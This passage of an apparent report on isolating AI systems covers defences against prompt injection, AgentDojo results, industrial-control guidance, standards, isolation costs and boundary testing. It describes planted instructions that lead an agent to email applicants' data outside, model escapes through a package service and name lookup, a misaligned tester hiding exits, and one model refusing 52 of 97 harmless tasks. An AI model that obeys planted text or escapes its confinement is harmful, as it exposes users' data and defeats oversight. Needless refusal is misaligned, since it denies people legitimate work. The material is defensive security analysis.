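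A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, too little for an instruction to email somebody a file. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without seeing its contents. A stranger could still cause a false calendar entry, so Norwick should allow this method only for actions that it can easily undo. The planner may also read the full email, but FIDES then treats everything that follows as untrusted and blocks important actions.

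These systems depend on people to label the data correctly. They also do not prevent misleading summaries, and an observer can learn a little about secret data from the order in which an agent uses its tools.

### Passing work between protected agents

Norwick might combine these ideas by using several agents, each with its own planner and reader. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail even when CaMeL protects every agent. In the paper's experiment, somebody had planted an instruction in a database. A coordinating agent asked the database agent for information on job applicants, had it summarised, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague over Slack.

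The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its planner read the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The protection failed at the handover because the message did not include the label marking the text as untrusted.

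Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by giving agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. The other carries data with its tags, and the receiving planner cannot read the data. An outsider may still influence which of the planned steps an agent takes, but cannot add new ones.

All these designs assume that the planner is honest, which is a weak assumption for a developer worried about misaligned models. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) drops this assumption and keeps secrets and actions outside the agent. When the agent requests an invoice, it receives a reference number and a short summary. It can propose sending the invoice to a particular person, and a policy engine approves or refuses that exact proposal. If the engine approves, separate software fetches and sends the invoice. If the agent changes the recipient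 after approval, the approval no longer matches and the software does not send the invoice.

The agent can still leak whatever the summaries contain, up to 512 characters per text field. It can also do anything the policy allows, including sending the wrong invoice to an approved person. Norwick's existing rule for weights is similar, because its custodians approve a specific operation rather than giving the requester general authority.

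### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

The most common test of these defences is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. The testers plant an instruction in data the agent will read, then check whether the agent completes the user's task, the attacker's or both. Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every attack in the same setting and assumed the attacker knew which tools the agent had.

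In tests with the language model GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. A simple defence that removes unneeded tools at the start reduced this to 20, and none succeeded against FIDES once it enforced its policies. The FIDES result is less surprising than it looks, because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every type of data that the test's attacks use. In a real office, somebody would have to label the data without knowing where attacks will come from.

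The protection reduced the share of ordinary banking tasks completed from 99 to 53 per cent. Many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment, which the policy forbids. The share fell less in office work, from 75 to 59 per cent, because few office tasks need the planner to see untrusted data. FIDES still did better than an ordinary agent under the same kind of policy, which completed 37 per cent of the office tasks.

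Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when it protected each agent separately, and none with the two channels. To measure the effect on task completion, they used 112 tasks from another benchmark, covering industrial maintenance and similar professional work. Protecting agents separately reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points, and the two channels reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the losses may shrink as models improve.

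| Defence and test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES on AgentDojo | 152 without, 0 with | 84% without, 50% with (average of the four settings) |
| CaMeL with two channels, five models | 12.9% without, 0% with | 24.8 points lower on the separate benchmark |
| SecureClaw on AgentDojo | 31.5% without, 0.6% with | 70% without, 61% with |
| CaMeL on newly written attacks | 17.5% without, 2.5% with | 27.5% with |

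The rows used different models and attacks, so they do not show which defence is best. The last row comes from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) and differs sharply from *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks at comparable task performance. In the newer test, a filter called PromptArmor let through 7.5 per cent of attacks, but the system using it completed 90 per cent of tasks. The percentages suggest only about 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5 per cent may be a single attack. CaMeL's planner writes the program before seeing any results, so it also needs precise descriptions of what each tool returns. Missing descriptions can make CaMeL look worse than it is.

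The older attacks are becoming less informative as tests of defences. None of the original cases in *The Devil is in the Context* succeeded against a recent model, even without a defence. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but they warn that attackers who adapt to the model might still succeed. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks.

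The number of tasks completed without help may also be the wrong measure of data tracking's drawbacks. Many companies already require a person to approve every important action, and Kolluri and colleagues point out that data tracking can remove the need for some of those approvals. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. The researchers' own system, PRUDENTIA, gives the planner the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. PRUDENTIA completed 59 per cent of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50 per cent for FIDES and 24 per cent for the ordinary agent.

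PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the employee can approve the email once, and the agent then does all ten without asking again. People may also read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. However, an employee who vouches for a malicious email has approved everything in it. Kolluri and colleagues also exclude attacks hidden in a tool's description, so even with data tracking, Norwick would still have to check every MCP connector before trusting it.

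### AI in industrial control

Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, such as generators, pumps and traffic signals. A wrong command to this equipment can injure people. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies published voluntary guidance on connecting AI to it, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance covers both the data that leaves a plant for an AI system and the commands that might come back.

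One of its examples is an AI system that predicts when a generator will fail, so that staff can repair it first. The obvious design lets the system log in to the plant's network to fetch the readings it needs, but this would require the plant to accept connections from outside, which anyone who took over the AI system could also use.

CISA prefers that the plant push its data out. A machine inside sends readings or summaries to a staging area, and the AI system collects them there without lasting access to the plant. For data that goes on to the business network, the guidance recommends one-way transfer and a staging area with audited records. An outward-facing data diode could enforce the one-way transfer in hardware.

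Biba's rule fits this arrangement well because trustworthy readings flow out to less trusted systems and nothing flows back that could influence the equipment. The same outward link would be wrong for Norwick's weight store, where the main danger is theft. Plants also have sensitive information to protect. CISA says network diagrams and safety documentation are highly valuable to attackers, and warns that a model trained on plant readings may retain information about them for longer.

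CISA advises limiting active control by AI unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The guidance places them mostly in the business network, where they work on exported data, while smaller predictive models may run closer to the machines. If AI adjusts the control logic, operators should set safety limits, compare its output with other sensors and add points where a person can intervene. The plant also needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

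In the generator example, the AI system can only read data and recommend maintenance, and staff decide whether to act. Waiting for their decision causes little trouble because the system is meant to predict failures 30 days ahead. It would be a much greater problem in a process that needs a correction every second.

An operator who accepts every recommendation also connects the two sides of the boundary, because the AI system's decisions pass back across it unchecked. False alarms make careful checking harder. If the system checked 200 generators every week and raised a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, staff would receive about 100 false alarms a year, and perhaps only a handful of real ones. CISA therefore wants operators to know how false alarms compare with real faults, and to keep the skills to check a machine themselves, for instance by its temperature or vibration.

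A plant may also connect its control systems to the internet unintentionally, because some control equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises buyers to ask whether the AI can run on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to insist on being able to turn the AI features off.

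## What standards ask for, what isolation costs and how it is tested

CISA's advice to industrial plants is voluntary, and so is nearly everything governments have published about isolating AI systems. The documents vary in how precisely they specify the separation.

### What the main documents require

The loosest wording is in the 2023 guidelines that the NCSC published with agencies from 17 other countries. They call for "appropriate segregation of environments holding sensitive code or data", in research and development as well as in public services. A developer could claim to meet this with anything from a few firewall rules to an air gap.

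The NSA's 2024 guidance is more specific about weights. It advises operators to "aggressively isolate weight storage", for example in a protected vault, a hardware security module or a "highly restricted zone", meaning a separate dedicated enclave. This guidance applies more directly to a customer with its own copy of Norwick's model than to Norwick, which developed it.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is European standard EN 304 223. Under its Principle 6, developers "shall" create dedicated environments for development and model tuning. Technical controls must keep these environments separate and give each user only the access they need. Training data from non-public sources may be present only in the training and development environments. A Norwick engineer who copied licensed text into public serving to investigate a strange answer would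 break this rule.

Principle 6 has no equivalent rule for weights. Another provision requires "proportionate protections" for weights that could be confidential, but leaves developers to decide what is proportionate. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. That deadline does not apply to developers, who have to comply with the standard only if a law or contract requires it or if they claim to conform.

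The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is backed by a binding law, the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) covers only providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. Signatories accept that they will often need measures at least as good as the state of the art. According to the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025), their security measures include preventing unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insiders. How strict these measures must be depends on a stated "Security Goal". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the code requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and the buildings and equipment that house them.

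Georgetown University's research centre CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and the Commission begins enforcement on 2 August 2026.

NIST is preparing "control overlays" for AI, which select controls from its general security catalogue and adapt them to a particular use, as the SL5 draft also does. NIST lets organisations borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" as they find relevant. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, ahead of a first public draft (NIST, 2026). It also plans to map the catalogue to its existing advice for AI developers (NIST, 2025).

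| Document | What it asks for on separation | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 2023 | "Appropriate" segregation of sensitive code and data | Nobody |
| NSA, 2024 | Isolated weight storage, for example in a highly restricted zone | Nobody |
| ETSI, EN 304 223 | Separate development and tuning environments, which alone may hold non-public training data | Those whom a law, contract or claim of conformity commits to it |
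| European Commission, code of practice | Protection against network intruders, insiders and theft of unreleased parameters | Signatories by choice, though the AI Act binds all providers it covers |
| NIST, overlays | Controls chosen for each type of AI use, in outline by January 2026 | Nobody |

The NCSC, the NSA and ETSI do not require an air gap or set a limit on outgoing data. Norwick's four zones would probably satisfy all three, even with the indirect route from its laptops to the weight store.

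### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul, describing how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

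A company's score does not reliably show how strong its isolation is, because protection against model theft was only one of the subjects scored. Stelling and colleagues also assessed written commitments, which may differ from what a company does.

Some commitments are fairly concrete. Anthropic has announced limits on outgoing data, and OpenAI has said it will train its most capable models without access to the live internet. Earlier plans were weaker. In a proposal for a national programme, published by the US think tank IFP, Nevo criticises Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo also finds no commitment by OpenAI to concrete security measures for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

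Outsiders can read a company's framework and compare it with earlier versions, but they cannot inspect the company's firewall rules or measure how fast data can leave its network. Most frameworks also contain phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, so it is unclear whether anyone independent inside those companies checks this.

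California's law SB-53 gives the frameworks some legal force. Large developers must publish one and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to be vague, because a company that promises "appropriate" isolation is harder to fine than one that promises a limit of 4 kB/s. The EU's code reduces this problem somewhat by requiring signatories to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

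### What isolation costs

The largest drawback of isolation for many developers is probably slower research. If 50 of Norwick's researchers each lost two hours of an eight-hour day to reviews and approvals, the company would lose the work of about 12 full-time people.

Separate zones also need more hardware. Suppose the research cluster and the weight store each need 1,000 chips at their busiest, but rarely at the same time, so a shared pool of 1,400 would serve both. Two separate pools need 2,000 chips, about 43 per cent more.

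Isolation also delays updates. If staff take three days to check an update and a courier visits the isolated zone once a week, a security fix takes between three and ten days to arrive. An attacker who learns of the flaw from the published fix has that long to exploit the flaw, though the isolation should make it harder to reach.

Secure buildings cost more to build and staff. Under the US rules for classified facilities that Thiergart and colleagues adapt, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved containers. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock takes 336 hours a week, more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for holidays. Escorting visitors also takes up scarce staff time. If a technician spends six hours repairing a machine in a red zone, a custodian must stay with them throughout.

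The SL5 draft limits links between sites. If those limits confined Norwick's largest training run to one site, that site would need enough power for all the run's chips. IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would need "tens of billions" of dollars. It wants the US government to own them and to begin with small pilots that run finished models but do not train new ones.

### Ready by 2028 or 2029

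The SL5 Task Force does not expect developers to accept all these costs immediately. It aims for readiness by 2028 or 2029, with six months to activate SL5 after a decision. Thiergart and colleagues point out that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

Six months is enough to reach SL5 only if the slow work is already finished. If Norwick decided in March 2029 that its new model needed SL5, it could move the weights, close network connections and retrain staff by September, but it could not design a new chip or put up a shielded building in that time.

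### Whether to pay now

IFP argues for starting early because the US would still be years from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, even if its national security depended on it tomorrow. Attackers may also adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who need evaluations and approvals first.

The market may not lead developers to invest enough in security, because a developer bears only part of the harm from a compromise. For instance, a foreign state could plant a backdoor for use in a war without affecting the developer's peacetime profits. Competition makes the problem worse, since a developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

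That last point is also a reason for a single developer to wait. If the most careful company slows down and its rivals do not, a less careful company may end up with the most capable model. The requirements are also unsettled, and the answer to the SL5 draft's open question about links between sites could change where a developer should build. A developer could also fix cheaper problems first. Shielded rooms would not have stopped the escapes through OpenAI's package service and name-lookup server.

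A company and a government might disagree about whether preparing for SL5 is worth the money. Suppose preparation would cost Norwick $200 million and cut the time it needs to reach SL5 from three years to six months. If there is a 10 per cent chance that Norwick will ever need SL5, preparation avoids an average of three months of inadequate protection (0.1 × 30). It is worth the money if each of those months would cost more than about $67 million. Norwick might estimate its own loss at $30 million a month and decline, while a government that also counted everyone else's losses might estimate $300 million.

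IFP recommends developing the tools now without necessarily deploying them, and says this would not in itself slow AI progress. Developing them would still take security engineers away from other work. Developers of the most capable models should probably start now on chip designs, building plans and staff vetting, because these take longest. They can leave the measures that slow research most, such as closing outside connections, until a model justifies them, but this is no reason to delay repairing the boundaries they already have.

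### How to test a boundary

A firewall's settings record what somebody meant to block. To find out whether the boundary works, a developer has to try to cross it.

The simplest test is an automated attempt to connect out. Norwick could set up a test server on the internet and run a small program in the weight store that tries to reach it directly, by name lookup, and through each service the store is allowed to use. Every attempt should fail. The server must log what arrives, because the program would also get no reply if its message got out and the boundary blocked only the answer. Norwick also has to check from an ordinary laptop that the server is running, since every attempt would also fail if the server had crashed.

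A trial exfiltration tests the permitted connections as well. The US catalogue behind the SL5 draft calls for such tests, and Thiergart and colleagues let each developer decide how often to run them. Norwick could put a terabyte of random numbers in the weight store and ask a team to get as much out as possible. At the limit of 4 kB/s, no more than about 115 megabytes should arrive in eight hours. If more arrives, some data is leaving by a route the limit does not cover. The test also shows how long the security staff take to notice.

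Outside testers are useful because the people who designed a boundary tend to share the same wrong assumptions about it. The NSA recommends hiring them for audits and penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in) before an AI system goes into use. ETSI requires developers to test everything they release, but only recommends that the testers be independent. IFP wants the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and employees' logins. It argues that commercial testers cannot replicate the most advanced state techniques. Testers' reports would be valuable to a real attacker, so a developer would have to protect them as carefully as its keys.

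AI models can keep testing between these visits. OpenAI's attacking agents already do this, though they evidently missed some vulnerabilities, since outside evaluators reported more. Models are well suited to trying thousands of combinations every night, but a model that is good at finding ways out needs strong confinement itself. A misaligned model might also find a way out and not report it. Using several different models, and planting a few known weaknesses to see which ones they report, would help reveal this.

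A single test at launch soon goes out of date. Suppose Norwick's staff make 20 changes to its networks and services on each of 250 working days, and one change in 1,000 accidentally opens a way out. They would create about five openings a year, and the chance of a year without any would be under 1 per cent (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). An opening would last six months on average before the next test if Norwick tested once a year, and less than a day if it tested every night.

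ETSI recommends repeating security tests after major updates. A one-line change to a firewall rule can also open a boundary, and nobody may regard it as a major update. Nightly test scripts would catch many such mistakes, but they try only the routes that somebody has thought of, so they would probably have missed the unknown flaw in OpenAI's rebuilt package service. A developer therefore needs both frequent scripts and occasional test attacks by experts.

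### An isolated model in a German hospital

University Hospital Bonn has built some of these checks into a working service. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital's staff use a language model, DeepSeek-R1, on patient records that still contain names and other identifying details. The hospital has to keep the patient data from getting out, but it doesn't need to hide the model's weights, which anyone may download.

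The service runs on a single server with eight Nvidia A100 chips, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. At one byte per parameter, the model's 671 billion parameters would not fit, so the hospital uses a compressed version. Separate containers run the model, the chat page, the proxies and the monitoring tools, in three network zones:

- The entry zone accepts connections only from the hospital's own network.
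- The internal zone holds the model and the chat page, and has no route to any outside network.
- An optional exit zone holds "airlocks", proxies that may contact only specified internal addresses, such as the hospital's login directory.

The server's own firewall enforces these limits from outside the containers. If hostile code arrived in the model files or a software library, it could run inside its container but should not be able to send patient data out. However, as with any containers, a flaw in the shared kernel could let such code take over the server and switch off the firewall.

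Automated tests check that containers cannot reach public addresses by ping (a short message used to check whether a machine responds) or over an encrypted web connection. They also compare the firewall's rules and the airlocks' permitted addresses with the intended ones, and check that each container is connected only to the right networks. The hospital can repeat these tests after every update. The published list of tests does not mention name lookup, the route that OpenAI's model used in September 2026, so a hospital that copies the design should add a test for it.

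A monitor also checks the isolation while the service is running. If a forbidden outside connection becomes possible, the system shuts down the containers, even if nobody has used the connection. OpenAI's training run in September, by contrast, continued for hours after an alert. With automatic shutdown, however, a harmless configuration mistake could stop the service for everyone. Radiologists can write their own reports for an afternoon, but the same rule would be dangerous for a system that patients' lives depended on.

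In July 2025, 22 radiologists, most of them still in training, used the service for a week. The system passed all its automated tests, and the monitor detected no outside connections. Answers typically began after about three seconds and continued at roughly 25 tokens a second. The radiologists gave median scores of 10 out of 10 for stability and 7 for speed. Nowak and colleagues attribute the lower speed score to the older hardware rather than the isolation. The system never handled more than two requests at once, so the pilot provides little evidence of how it performs as a service for more than 10,000 employees.

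Isolation did not make the model's answers more reliable. Three of the 16 radiologists who used it to draft conclusions from their findings reported at least one critical error, a mistake that could harm a patient if uncorrected. Six of the ten tasks, including translation and simplifying reports for patients, had no reported critical errors, though only two people rated translation. The radiologists reported these errors themselves, and no independent panel checked the answers.

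The security results are also limited because the team that built the system tested it, and one uneventful week does not show how it would withstand a skilled attacker. However, the hospital's information security officer required a live audit before approving it. The data protection officer limited the storage of chats to 30 days because they are a new collection of sensitive data. The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that use stayed voluntary and the hospital did not collect usage statistics to monitor staff. These approvals allowed the hospital to process identifiable patient records, which many hospitals do not allow staff to send to outside AI services.

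Nowak and colleagues suggest running AI agents on the same system. They regard the contents of internal databases as trusted, so they expect a lower risk of prompt injection if the agents use only those databases. That may be too optimistic, because patient files often include letters and reports from outside the hospital. An instruction hidden in one of these could make an agent alter a record, even though the firewall would stop the agent from sending the record out.
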